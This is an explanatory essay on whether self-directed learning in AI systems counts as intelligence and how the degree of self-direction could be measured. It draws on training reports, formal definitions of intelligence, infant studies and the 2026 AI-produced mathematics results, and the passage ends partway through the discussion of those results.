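# Self-directed learning in AI: whether it counts as intelligence and how it is measured

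## What a learning system can decide for itself

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence, a program gets better at a task by adjusting itself to data rather than by following a solution a programmer wrote out. People usually decide what data to collect, what tasks to set, what counts as a good result and which method of adjustment to use. In self-directed learning, the system makes at least one of these decisions itself. People disagree about whether this makes the system more intelligent and about how to measure its degree of self-direction.

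*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in full how the Allen Institute for AI, a research non-profit, built a family of language models, and it is largely an account of human decisions. The team drew a mix of about 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) from a cleaned pool of 9 trillion, including web pages, academic PDFs and code. It planned how large the adjustments to the model would be at each point of this stage, beginning with 2,000 warm-up steps. For a later stage, it gathered prompts in mathematics, coding, instruction following and general chat, and decided how to mark the answers in each. The smaller of the two models tried each candidate prompt eight times, and the team threw out those it solved six or more times. After filtering and mixing, 104,869 prompts remained. Staff also put informal questions to candidate versions of the model, a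 "vibe-test", before deciding which to keep.

Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) argue in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* that children switch between ways of learning by themselves, while learning in current AI is "outsourced" to human experts. Their example is a toddler with a new toy, who may poke at it at random, copy another child, follow a caretaker's instructions, or stop and imagine what else the toy could do.

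Experiments confirm that infants choose what to explore. *Observing the unexpected enhances infants' learning and exploration* (2015) reports that 11-month-olds explored an object more, and learned more about it, after it seemed to break a rule of physics. According to Smithsonian Magazine, infants in the study who saw a toy car appear to pass through a wall banged the car, while those who saw it appear to roll over an open gap picked it up and dropped it.

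Toddlers are evidence that a learner can choose what to learn, but only weak evidence that choosing improves the learning. In *Infants Learn What They Want to Learn*, Begus, Gliga and Southgate (2014) held up pairs of unfamiliar objects, waited for a 16-month-old to point at one, and then demonstrated a use for either that object or the other. Ten minutes later, the 16 infants reproduced 40.6% of the actions on objects they had pointed to (13 actions) and 12.5% of those on the other objects (4 actions). In *No Evidence for Curiosity‐Driven Information Selection Advantage in Infants’ Novel Word Learning*, Bazhydai, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested 75 infants aged 20 to 23 months. One group heard the name of whichever object they looked at for 700 milliseconds, another heard names in an order that a different infant had generated, and the rest heard them in random order. All the groups learned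 the words at better than chance, and the infants who chose did no better than the others. Both results can be right, since looking at an object may show less desire to learn about it than pointing does, and learning words may differ from learning actions.

### How people train a language model

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters or weights. The two Olmo 3 models have 7 billion and 32 billion of them. Training changes the weights so as to increase or reduce some quantity, the training objective. When the quantity measures error, so that lower is better, its name is the loss. Dupoux and colleagues write this kind of training as

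$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\ \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x_{\text{in}}),\, x_{\text{tar}}\big)$$

Here 𝒟 is the source of data and x is one example from it. A rule splits the example into an input and a target. For a language model, the input is a stretch of text and the target is the next token. The model f, with weights θ, predicts the target from the input, and the loss ℒ measures how far off the prediction is. Training searches for the weights θ* that minimize the average loss. A model trained only to predict text this way is called a base model.

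Base models continue text, which is not the same as answering questions well. Post-training is the later training that turns one into a useful assistant or reasoner. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the team first had the model imitate worked answers, then trained it to prefer the better of two answers, and finished with reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning a system acts, receives a number for the result (the reward), and adjusts itself to collect more reward. The quantity to increase is

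$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^T r_T \,\big]$$

where the policy π is the system's way of picking an action in a given situation, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards for its successive actions, 𝔼 stands for the average over many attempts, and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When Olmo 3 worked on mathematics, the action was a written solution. The reward was 1 if a checking program found that the answer matched the reference and 0 if it did not.

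The choice of problems matters because, under the Olmo 3 method, a model learns nothing from problems that are far too easy or far too hard. The model answers the same prompt several times, and the training code subtracts the group's average reward from the reward of each answer. Suppose one answer out of four is right. The average reward is 0.25, so the right answer scores +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25, and training makes answers like the right one more likely. If all four are right or all four are wrong, every score is zero and the computation spent on the prompt is wasted.

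A curriculum is the order and difficulty of the tasks a system learns from. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), an account of post-training for the DeepSeek-V4 family of models, describes a curriculum that people set entirely beforehand. It had three stages with fixed proportions of material. The last stage began 70% of the way through and shifted back towards code and writing formal optimisation problems. Staff could watch a dashboard, but the schedule did not change in response to anything the model did in training.

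### Four choices

Both formulas contain things that adjusting the weights does not change. The data, the tasks, the loss or reward, and the adjustment procedure must each come from people or from the learning system.

1. Which data to gather. Builders of web datasets have long relied on hand-written rules to keep or drop pages. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, describe a crawler, Craw4LLM, that instead estimates how much a page would help training and uses the estimate to decide which links to follow. It reached over 95% of the performance of an ideal selection while fetching 21% of the pages.

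2. Which goals or tasks to practise. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Colas, Karch and colleagues define a goal as a pair: a compact description of what to reach, and a function that measures progress towards it. Normally engineers write the list of goals. An autotelic agent generates its own, as when a simulated robot sets itself new positions into which to push a block.

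3. What counts as success. A robot might pick its own target positions while an engineer's formula decides how close is close enough, so this choice is separate from the choice of goal. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a review, includes self-rewarding language models, which grade their own answers and then train on the grades.

4. How the learning itself works. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) gives the example of a robot whose training procedure changes from imitating demonstrations to reinforcement learning once imitation stops improving a skill. Yang (2026), in *Continually self-improving AI*, a Stanford dissertation, treats the reliance on algorithms that human researchers can discover as one of the limits on present models, and has an AI system search over learning algorithms.

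In these examples, "the system" often includes more than the network whose weights change. In Craw4LLM, for instance, a scorer separate from the model makes the selection that the model benefits from.

Few systems make all four choices, and many make only one. *Actor-Curator* (2026) describes a method that keeps adapting which problems a language model trains on. A training problem is both a piece of data and a task, so for language models the first two choices often overlap. The reinforcement learning algorithm, the reward model and the collection of problems stay fixed. So does the distribution of problems that defines good overall performance, which people set. Autotelic agents make more of the choices. They gather data by acting, generate goals and reward themselves for reaching them. But people chose the algorithms by which they learn to reach those goals, and Colas and colleagues note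 that these do not differ much from standard reinforcement learning.

### Long runs, missing labels and automated pipelines

An agent can work for days without supervision and learn nothing. *Who Improves the Robot?* separates the loop in which a robot acts from the loop in which it improves. While acting, the robot uses its current abilities and records what happens, but those abilities do not change. Nothing carries over to later tasks until another process reads those records and changes the parts the robot uses to act. Scales of agent autonomy mostly grade how much a system does before a person steps in, so a system could rate highly even if its weights have not changed since its release.

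The term "self-supervised learning" can also mislead. It means that the targets come from the data itself, as the next token does, so nobody has to label examples by hand. Olmo 3 learned this way from trillions of tokens, but people chose the mix. Dupoux and colleagues point out that such methods need a source of data and a rule for turning it into inputs and targets, that both usually take considerable human expertise, and that the methods have no built-in way to decide what data to get next. People therefore still make the first of the four choices.

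Automation is the hardest of these to tell apart from self-direction, because both come in degrees and they often occur together. A hand-written filter that runs over billions of web pages saves a lot of labour, but it only applies rules its programmer chose. *SIA* (2026) describes a more ambitious system, which people give a task specification and a verifier (a program that checks results). It then improves its own weights and its scaffold (the prompts, tool rules and other code around the model) without further human intervention. SIA directs part of its learning, since it works out how to change itself, but people still set the task and the test of success.

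The same caution applies to a continuum that *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* takes from an essay by the AI company Anthropic. It runs from people writing all the code, through coding agents, to agents that design and train their successors. Movement along it shows a change in who does the work, but an agent at the far end could still be building its successor to a specification that people wrote.

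### What "without human direction" can mean

In the weaker sense, self-directed learning means that no person chooses anything while the learning goes on. Yang and colleagues use roughly this standard in their survey. They require a self-improvement loop to run without ongoing human annotation or correction, but allow it to use outside verifiers, reward models and teacher models.

The condition is easy to meet, and part of Olmo 3's training meets it. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the code dropped prompts on which every answer had earned the same reward, and kept drawing new ones until it had a full batch. The model's own successes and failures, rather than a person, determined which prompts it learned from, but engineers had written the rule for that purpose.

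The stronger reading requires that no person shaped the rule by which the system chooses. No artificial system fully meets this requirement. *Who Improves the Robot?* describes a loop that rewrites the improvement procedure, but somebody has to supply the first version. Even the autonomous learner that Dupoux and colleagues propose has a hardwired controller. Toddlers would not fully meet the requirement either. Infants are born inclined to look at faces and listen to voices, which filters their data before they have chosen anything, and adults shape much of what follows. In *Sampling statistics are like story creation*, a study of 32 toddlers in a room full of toys, the researchers counted a toy as chosen when either the child or the parent handled it. They had the parents join in partly because toddlers explore less when they play alone.

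The stronger condition is therefore better treated as a matter of degree than as a pass-or-fail test, based on how directly human decisions determine the system's choices. In Olmo 3's filter, the human influence is very direct, because people set the exact rule for dropping prompts. It is less direct in *Actor-Curator*, where the system adapts its selection during training to raise a reward that people fixed. It would be less direct still in a system that also revised its own measure of success, though designers would still have chosen the system's starting point.

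## What definitions of intelligence say about self-directed learning

Whether directing its own learning makes a system more intelligent depends on the definition of intelligence, and researchers have not agreed on one. Two students might study for the same number of hours and get the same exam mark, one following a teacher's plan and the other a plan she made herself. Under some definitions, the second student is more intelligent only because she made the plan. These definitions treat self-direction as constitutive of intelligence, meaning part of what the word refers to. Under others, her plan would count only if it had earned her a better mark, or the same mark in less time. These treat self-direction as instrumental, a means to whatever the definition measures. If a definition ignores a choice altogether, self-direction in that choice is irrelevant.

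Under a single definition of intelligence, the four choices can matter to different degrees. For example, it may matter a great deal whether a system picks its own data but not at all whether it picks its own goals.

### Success at goals that come from outside

Computer scientists Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists, looked for what they had in common, and arrived at this: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An environment can be a game, a maze or an examination. At each step it sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The formal version is

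$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\; V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here Υ(π) is the intelligence of the agent π. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and μ is one of them. V is the total reward π can expect to collect in μ. K(μ) is the complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each environment has a weight of 2 to the minus K(μ), which halves with each extra bit, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024 and one that takes 11 bits has a weight of 1/2,048.

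Simple environments weigh more because an agent with limited evidence does best to assume the simplest explanation that fits. People asked what follows 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Specialized systems score low because the measure sums over all environments. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue earns a lot of reward in one fairly complex environment and little elsewhere, so it scores below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought rewards.

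The formula has no term for the goal, which the environment defines through rewards. An agent that set its own goal and pursued it at the expense of the reward would therefore score lower. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent instead, but rejected the idea because each agent would then have only one. One of the definitions they started from included the person's own choice of goal, which the formula leaves out. In that definition, the psychologist Robert Sternberg described intelligence as skill in achieving "whatever it is you want to attain in your life".

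In Legg and Hutter's definition, choosing what to explore counts through the reward it earns. They compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 at every step with one that explores for 80 steps, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1.0 at every step. After 100 steps, the explorer has a total of 36 against about 90. It catches up at step 640, and after 1,000 steps it has 936 against 900. Which agent is better depends on how much late rewards are worth. In the final formula, each environment determines this, because its total reward is capped at 1 and so its rewards cannot stay high forever.

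A program gets credit for everything it finds by exploring, no matter who wrote its rule for exploring. The crude table-keeping program, for example, takes a random action 10% of the time only because its programmers set it to do so.

Under this definition, the most intelligent possible agent is AIXI, a theoretical agent that gets the highest score. At every step, it considers all the environments that fit its history, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real program can do this, because none can compute K. AIXI chooses its own data, since each action affects what it sees next, but its goals come entirely from outside because it never chooses what to be rewarded for.

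The formula also takes no interest in how an agent came by its abilities, and this is where Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, parts company with it. With enough training data or enough built-in knowledge, engineers can "buy" almost any level of skill for a system that could learn little by itself. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", relative to what the system knew at the start, how much experience it had, and how far it had to generalize. In slightly simplified notation,

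$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\; \omega_T\, \theta_T \sum_{C} \Pr(C)\, \frac{GD_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}} \;\right]$$

T is a task, θ is the level of skill that counts as solving it, and ω is the value the evaluator places on solving it. C is a curriculum, which for Chollet means the whole sequence of situations, responses and feedback that a system goes through while learning a task. The sum covers only the curricula that end with the task solved, each weighted by its probability. P is priors, the share of the solution that was already in the system before training. E is experience, the relevant new information the system received, measured on the same scale as P. GD is generalization difficulty, the share of a good solution that the system could not get from its starting state together with the simplest program that handled every training situation.

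Suppose two systems always solve a task with a generalization difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. If one needs experience of 0.2, its ratio is 0.6/0.3, or 2. If the other needs 0.5, its ratio is 0.6/0.6, or 1. The first system is twice as intelligent on this task.

This definition can be applied to active learning, in which the system chooses which examples to have labelled or which experiments to run. Chollet writes that a curriculum "can model both teaching and active learning", and that better curricula raise the intelligence a system displays. But skipping useless data does not raise the score, because E leaves out whatever is irrelevant or already familiar. In Chollet's example, a slow learner that needs all 100 steps of a curriculum has all 100 counted, while a fast learner absorbs everything it needs in the first 10 steps and the other 90 do not count against it.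 The fast learner's score would be the same if it had chosen to stop at step 10.

Choosing its own data can also make a system more likely to solve the task at all, and can give it information when it is ready to absorb it the first time. A good teacher can do both and raise the system's score just as much, so self-direction in data is instrumental here, as it is for Legg and Hutter. The learning procedure is more central to the definition, since Chollet holds that the strategies by which a learner turns experience into knowledge are intelligence. It does not matter whether the learner or an engineer devised those strategies.

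Choosing a goal does not raise a system's score by itself. The evaluator sets ω, the value placed on each task, which can be zero for tasks unrelated to human life. Chollet assumes that the system wants to become skilled, but does not try to model why. A system that invented a game and mastered it would not raise its score. If the game later helped it with a task on the evaluator's list, the system would already have that knowledge when training began, so the knowledge would count as priors, in the denominator.

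A footnote in the same work says that children play games and pick up knowledge they have no immediate use for, often from curiosity, and that this prepares them for situations nobody foresaw. A ten-year-old who had learned only how to get the most sweets would cope badly with anything new. Goals that a learner sets for itself may therefore be very useful over a lifetime, but the basic formula cannot measure this benefit because it assumes the system starts each task blank. Chollet notes that one could extend the formula to lifelong learning.

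Goals are more prominent in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded. It presents a test made up of unfamiliar games without instructions. The report lists goal-setting, "a cornerstone of autonomy", as one of four components of intelligence in agents, along with exploration, modelling the environment, and planning. But the designers decide what counts as winning each level, and the standard prompt includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." The player has to work out what winning consists of, and would lose marks for pursuing something it found more interesting. It is therefore inferring a goal, which is a useful skill for a self-directed learner but not the same as choosing one.

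The test treats data differently from the 2019 formula. It measures efficiency by counting actions, so aimless exploration, which the formula doesn't penalize, lowers the score.

### Coping without enough knowledge or time

The definition in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, 2019) does not allow engineers to make every decision about learning in advance, whereas the definitions so far would if the results were good enough. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as a system's capacity "to adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system has no procedure that it knows will solve the problem. Resources are insufficient when it has such a procedure but cannot run it, usually for lack of time.

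According to Wang, an intelligent system works under three conditions. It is finite, so it has to manage its memory and processing time rather than merely use them. It works in real time, so new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer may be worthless. It is also open, so its tasks can have any content, even if they conflict with its beliefs or exceed its abilities. Because such a system cannot rely on a fixed procedure for each type of problem, it has to choose which possibilities to consider and put together a one-off process for each case. Wang describes the opposite of intelligence as "having a constant and invariant ability", so a sorting program has no intelligence even if it never makes a mistake.

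Wang's definition makes some self-direction part of what intelligence is. If engineers had decided beforehand how the system would spend its time and what it would conclude from each experience, it would be running an ordinary program. The tasks can all come from other people, since Wang requires that there be no restriction on what the system "can be told or asked to do". The learning procedure can be partly set in advance. Wang's own reasoning system, NARS, combines its steps of inference in new ways for each problem, but the rules for the individual steps stay fixed.

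Under Wang's definition, a system that adjusts sensibly based on its past experience has adapted, even if the world then changes and the adjustment does harm. Legg and Hutter illustrate this intuition with a story. A questioner points to a series of $10 notes, asking "Yes or No?" each time, and hands over the note whenever the player answers yes. In the thirteenth round, without warning, he shoots anyone who answers yes. A player who has noticed the pattern says yes and dies, while a less intelligent one may say no and live. Legg and Hutter handle such cases by averaging over all environments, so that sensible behaviour succeeds overall. Wang's definition does not need the average because it counts an attempt to adapt whether or not it succeeds.

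*Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a reply to Wang, proposes that success at tasks should play a slightly larger role in the definition, as it does when people call an animal or a human expert intelligent. The difference affects how to judge self-directed learning like that of the toddlers studied by Bazhydai and colleagues, who learned no more words when they chose which objects to hear named. Their choosing added nothing under a definition based on success, but under Wang's, a learner shows intelligence by choosing reasonably given what it knows, whether or not the choice improves its results.

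Wang's *A General Theory of Intelligence* adds that, other things being equal, a system is more intelligent if it adapts faster, accepts more forms of input, or makes better use of its resources. Choosing data well would probably help a system adapt faster and use its resources better, so it is also instrumental here. None of these comparisons involves who set the system's goals.

Thórisson (2020), a friendly critic of Wang, brings goals into the definition in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*. Thórisson points out that species adapt through evolution, and that even sand can be said to adapt to the bucket it is poured into. To exclude these cases, he adds that intelligent adaptation is "discretionarily constrained", meaning that the agent or somebody else can freely add conditions to it, such as doing the dishes before noon or without breaking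 any. The agent must also be able to invent such conditions, as a teacher does when deciding to mark assignments in the morning to keep the afternoon free for writing.

Thórisson calls the ability to "freely define, compare, and change goals" a hallmark of general intelligence, which makes choosing goals part of the definition. But the reason given is partly instrumental, since an agent that is more flexible about its goals can, other things being equal, solve more problems.

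### Whose goals, and whose learning

The neuroscientist Daeyeol Lee argues that an AI would have to seek solutions for its own sake to be truly intelligent. His book *Birth of Intelligence*, reviewed in The Next Web's *AI must have its own goals to be truly intelligent* (2021), defines intelligence as a living thing's ability to solve complex problems in varied environments "for its self-replication". Present AI systems work towards their builders' goals, and Lee calls them "surrogates of human intelligence".

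In the Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Defining intelligence a talk with Daeyeol Lee* (2023), Lee compares an AI system to a snail infected by a parasitic worm. The worm needs to get into a bird to reproduce, so it makes the snail behave in a way that gets it eaten by birds. Lee argued that the snail's movement expresses the worm's intelligence, and that an AI system's behaviour likewise expresses the intelligence of its designer.

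An autotelic agent, which makes its own goals, would not satisfy Lee's definition of intelligence. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Q&A* (2020), he holds that people will have created truly artificial intelligence only when they create artificial life that can physically replicate itself. Bacteria and trees already qualify as intelligent, although their responses to light or food are fixed in their genes. Lee's condition is that the goals serve the system itself, and a bacterium meets it without choosing to replicate or directing its learning. Learning still helps on this view, because an animal that learns can change its behaviour within its lifetime instead of waiting for its species to evolve.

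Legg and Hutter mention much the same idea as a warning that if survival or the number of offspring were the measure of success, bacteria might be the most intelligent life on Earth. Lee can answer that the complexity of the problems and the variety of the environments also count, which puts humans ahead. But Lee's definition still requires replication, so a machine that solved every open problem in science but made no copies of itself would be a surrogate.

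One can accept that intelligence sometimes belongs to the designer and still reject replication as the test. Chollet credits the intelligence behind a chess program to the researchers who created it, since they did the work of acquiring the skill. On that view, the remedy is a machine that acquires skills itself. Dupoux and colleagues similarly complain that learning in current AI is outsourced to engineers. They consider the ability to learn as humans do one key component of human intelligence and propose a design for a machine that would have it, but they do not define intelligence.

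The design has three parts. System A learns by observation, as infants do when they become tuned to human faces. At six months they can tell monkey faces apart as well as human ones, but by nine months they have lost this ability with monkeys. Training a language model on text is the same kind of learning. A learner that only observes has difficulty telling causes from coincidences. System B learns by acting, as a child does when learning to roll, crawl and walk. The machine version is reinforcement learning, which typically needs many attempts and a clearly specified reward. The two systems can help each other. System A can predict the results of actions, so System B needs fewer attempts, and System B can turn the head or move the body to provide System A with better input.

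System M, for meta-control, determines when System A and System B learn and what they learn from. It monitors summary signals, such as how wrong recent predictions were and how uncertain the system is, rather than processing images or sounds itself. It uses these signals to open or close the connections between System A, System B and a store of past episodes. In sleep, for example, the brain cuts itself off from the senses and muscles and keeps learning from replayed memories. In today's AI, according to Dupoux and colleagues, research scientists, engineers and students do the job of System M. They decide, for instance, when to switch a language model from predicting text to reinforcement learning.

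The way the parts change over a lifetime can be written as

$$A_{i+1},\, B_{i+1} = \mathrm{Update}(M,\, A_i,\, B_i,\, \mathrm{Env})$$

where i counts the steps of the machine's life and Env is its environment. M has no subscript because it stays the same throughout. A slower process modelled on evolution would produce it. A computer would simulate many whole lives, score each with a fitness function, and adjust the machine's starting design, including M, to improve the score. People would write the fitness function and the environments, and nothing else. Within its life, such a machine would choose its data and switch between ways of learning, and System M could hand the other parts targets and internal rewards. The final measure of success would remain a human choice.

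Dupoux and colleagues identify three abilities that animals have and current AI lacks: selecting their own training data, switching flexibly between ways of learning, and sensing how well they are doing. Without the third, a controller could not tell when the system was failing, so it would have no basis for choosing data or changing method. Sensing performance is still different from deciding what good performance is. They treat self-direction as both a component of human intelligence and a way to make AI reliable. Once in use, a model encounters situations unlike its training data, and a larger training set cannot solve this because the world keeps producing new cases.

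They think that fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is "probably decades away". They describe obstacles but give no calculation for this estimate. In the slow process, a whole life yields a single data point, so the search would need millions of simulated lives, each with millions of experiences. The simulated worlds would have to be realistic and run faster than real time.

Fast learning on a test would not be enough to refute this March 2026 forecast. As one test, Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing how many attempts people and machines need to learn a new video game, and ARC-AGI-3 is close to such a test. A high score would be strong evidence that a machine can learn unfamiliar tasks quickly, but weaker evidence that it could run its own training, because a model can work out a game within one session without any change to its weights. A better reason to doubt the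 forecast is that it rests on obstacles that apply mostly to one design. That design requires simulating millions of lives, which would be unnecessary if AI agents took over the engineers' decisions directly.

### The definitions compared

The table sets each position against the four choices: data, goals or tasks, the measure of success, and the learning procedure.

| Definition or position | Choices it rewards | Status of self-direction |
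|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter: reward earned across all computable environments | Data and learning procedure, through the reward they bring | Instrumental; irrelevant for the measure of success |
| Chollet: efficiency in acquiring skills | Data and learning procedure, whether the system or a teacher chooses | Instrumental; irrelevant for goals |
| ARC Prize Foundation: efficiency in unfamiliar games | Data, through economical exploration; inferring a goal but not choosing one | Instrumental |
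| Wang: adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources | Learning procedure, in part: how to use limited time and past experience; data, where good choices speed adaptation | Constitutive for managing its own resources; instrumental for data; irrelevant for goals |
| Thórisson: the same, with freely added constraints | As for Wang, plus goals | Constitutive, including for goals |
| Lee: solving complex problems for self-replication | None directly; the goals must serve the system, which need not have chosen them | Instrumental for learning; having its own goals is constitutive, choosing them is not |
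| Dupoux and colleagues: autonomous learning as a component of human intelligence | Data and learning procedure | Constitutive of human-like intelligence, and instrumental for reliability |

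## Arguments for and against counting self-direction as intelligence

Researchers define intelligence in ways that treat self-direction differently, but most of their definitions give a system credit for being able to learn. An argument for counting self-direction as intelligence can start there:

1. Intelligence includes the ability to learn.
2. Learning well requires choosing well what to learn.
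3. If people make these choices for a system, the system lacks the ability to make them.
4. So, of two systems that are otherwise alike, the one that makes these choices well for itself is more intelligent.

The conclusion applies only to systems that are otherwise alike. It does not imply that every self-directed system is more intelligent than every directed one, just as having a better memory does not make a person more intelligent than everyone with a worse one.

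### Is learning part of intelligence?

Someone could reject the argument's first step. After certain brain injuries, a person can no longer form new memories but can still reason well about a problem in front of her. Similarly, language models learn essentially "nothing" once people start using them, as Dupoux and colleagues point out, but they still write software and prove theorems.

Such cases show that a mind can be intelligent while learning very little. But the injured person has lost a mental ability that would help her cope better with an unfamiliar job. The argument requires only that learning be one of several parts of intelligence. A critic who thinks intelligence is purely the ability to reason with what one already knows can reject even that, and would consider self-directed learning irrelevant.

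### Who has to choose

The claim that learning well requires choosing well can mean that the learner must choose well, or that somebody must. Only the second, weaker reading is plausible in general. A violin teacher who hears that a student's bowing is uneven can pick the right piece for next week, and the student improves without knowing why the teacher chose it. Sometimes nobody has to choose well, because a system with enough time can read every book in the library, whether or not it is useful.

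The stronger reading, that the learner itself must choose well, holds in unfamiliar territory or under time pressure, but not everywhere. To choose well for a student, a teacher has to know the subject and have some idea of what the student already understands. Nobody knows an unexplored area of research that well, and a household robot may have no one to ask when it encounters an appliance its makers never saw. Lack of time has a similar effect, since a system that can read only ten books needs to pick the right ones.

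Suppose two systems become equally good at chemistry, one with a tutor planning every lesson and the other planning its own. If they are also equally good at everything else, including deciding what to study next, the self-taught system is not more intelligent because of how it learned. If the comparison covers only chemistry, the self-taught system may also be better at planning its own learning. This could be tested by having both learn geology without a tutor. If the tutored system did just as well, it already had that skill.

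A history of self-teaching is therefore fairly weak evidence of an ability. The self-taught system might have made lucky choices, or chemistry might be a subject you can learn in almost any order.

### Permission and ability

The argument's weakest step is inferring that the system cannot make the choices because people make them. A learner can have the ability to choose well without having permission to choose. For example, a gifted pupil whose school allows no departure from the syllabus chooses nothing, but she might choose very well if the school let her.

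A system can also have permission to choose without the ability. A robot arm that picks its next target position at random has complete permission, but its picks do not depend on anything it has learned, so it has no ability to choose. It may still learn a good deal, because random picks spread practice widely. Random choice can even be hard to beat, as it was for the toddlers who learned no more object names when they chose which ones to hear. One sensible measure of the ability is how much more a system learns from its own choices than from random ones.

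By that measure, a system can do worse than one with no judgement. For example, a self-learner might spend day and night multiplying longer and longer numbers, although it mastered the method long ago. It is diligent and free to choose its own work, but it would learn more mathematics from the gifted pupil's syllabus or from problems chosen at random.

A defender of the argument can reply that a pupil has spent years choosing games, books and friends outside school. A model trained only on problems people picked may never have been rewarded for picking a good one, so there is less reason to assume it has an undiscovered ability to do so. This doubt is fair, but base models learn many skills from text that nobody set out to teach them, and people often write about why they took up a problem. Without a test, one can say only that a system directed by other people has not shown that it can choose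 well.

The argument is stronger with that correction. Good judgement about what to learn then counts as part of intelligence even if the system is not allowed to use it, and permission alone does not make a system more intelligent.

### OpenAI's four thousand problems

In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers by an unreleased model, a real case that resembles the gifted pupil. The papers solved or made progress on 372 open problems. People had supplied the problems. OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 of them, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

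The model was proving things rather than learning them, so the case is only indirectly relevant to the argument. It shows how far a system can get when other people choose its targets.

A model that doesn't choose its own problems can still get very far. One such model proved that no algorithm can tell, for every equation built from whole numbers, unknowns, additions and multiplications, whether it has a solution in fractions. This settles a version of Hilbert's tenth problem. Anyone who thinks that choosing one's own problems is necessary for intelligence has to deny that this model is intelligent. Daeyeol Lee's definition implies that it isn't, but it seems easier to give up the claim that choosing one's own problems is necessary. The argument above still holds, because its conclusion is only that the same model would be more intelligent if it also had good judgement about which problems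 to take on.

The model did make choices inside the problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) explains that the question about fractions had stayed open because nobody could find a formula of the right kind to pick out the whole numbers among the fractions. The model's proof takes a route that does not need one. Leech and colleagues also report that OpenAI classed 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. Proving a special case is a modest choice of target, because it means settling for a part of the problem that is within reach.

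Judging which problems are worth attempting would save some effort. The model made progress on about 9% of the problems it received, and a mathematician with a good sense of which problems could be solved now might have skipped many of the others. But the saving may be small. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* gives the average effort per result as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of its chatbot, and Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this costs $100 to $1,000. If each failure cost as much as a success, all the failures together cost between $0.4 million and $3.6 million, so a large company can afford to try every problem on the list.

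Judgement would matter more for problems that are not on any list. The mathematician Xi Nanhua gives an example in 北京日报's *人工智能批量解题?* (2026), a Beijing newspaper article about the release. Euclid proved over two thousand years ago that there are infinitely many primes, and Euler later proved it again using infinite series, which opened up the field of analytic number theory. Nobody compiling a list of open problems would have included this theorem, because Euclid had already proved it.

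The hard part can also come before there is a problem to solve. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis (2026) says his second-best result is a theorem that takes only a few pages to prove "once you get the preliminaries right". A system given the finished statement would have had an easy task. Nicholas Williams, a mathematician quoted in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), similarly notes that mathematicians have to think about "what the good conjectures should be in the first place".

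It is less clear whether current models can do this. In the same newspaper article, the applied mathematician Cai Yunfeng says that AI can try out conjectures but may not be able to judge which problems deserve study. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes text messages sent on the night of the release by Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked towards one of the results. She imagines mathematics becoming "heavenly" for people with vision and creative ideas that AI could help to check and carry out. These are expert opinions, and it is difficult to observe that a model chooses problems badly when nobody has asked it to choose. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* lists making interesting conjectures among the abilities it could not measure.

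Speed of output does not settle the matter either. In August, Gowers (2026) argued in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* that language models could not yet be better than all humans at all aspects of mathematics, because their speed would then have led to far more results than had appeared. Two months later, models were producing results in such numbers. This removes his evidence that they fall short in some aspect, but they could produce that many results by being extremely good at solving problems and only average at posing them.

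When a group calling itself the Association for Human Mathematics objected that mathematicians "did not ask for this work to be done", Aaronson imagined G. H. Hardy, the Cambridge mathematician, asking Ramanujan who had asked him to prove all those bizarre identities. This is a convincing defence of anybody's right to work on a problem. But the comparison also helps to show what is missing in the model's case, because nobody had given Ramanujan a list of identities to prove, whereas OpenAI gave its model the problems.

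The best-known result since then follows the same pattern. Pagel (2026) recounts in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* that on November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis working with the company's model Claude. The Clay Mathematics Institute had named the problem one of its seven prize problems in 2000.

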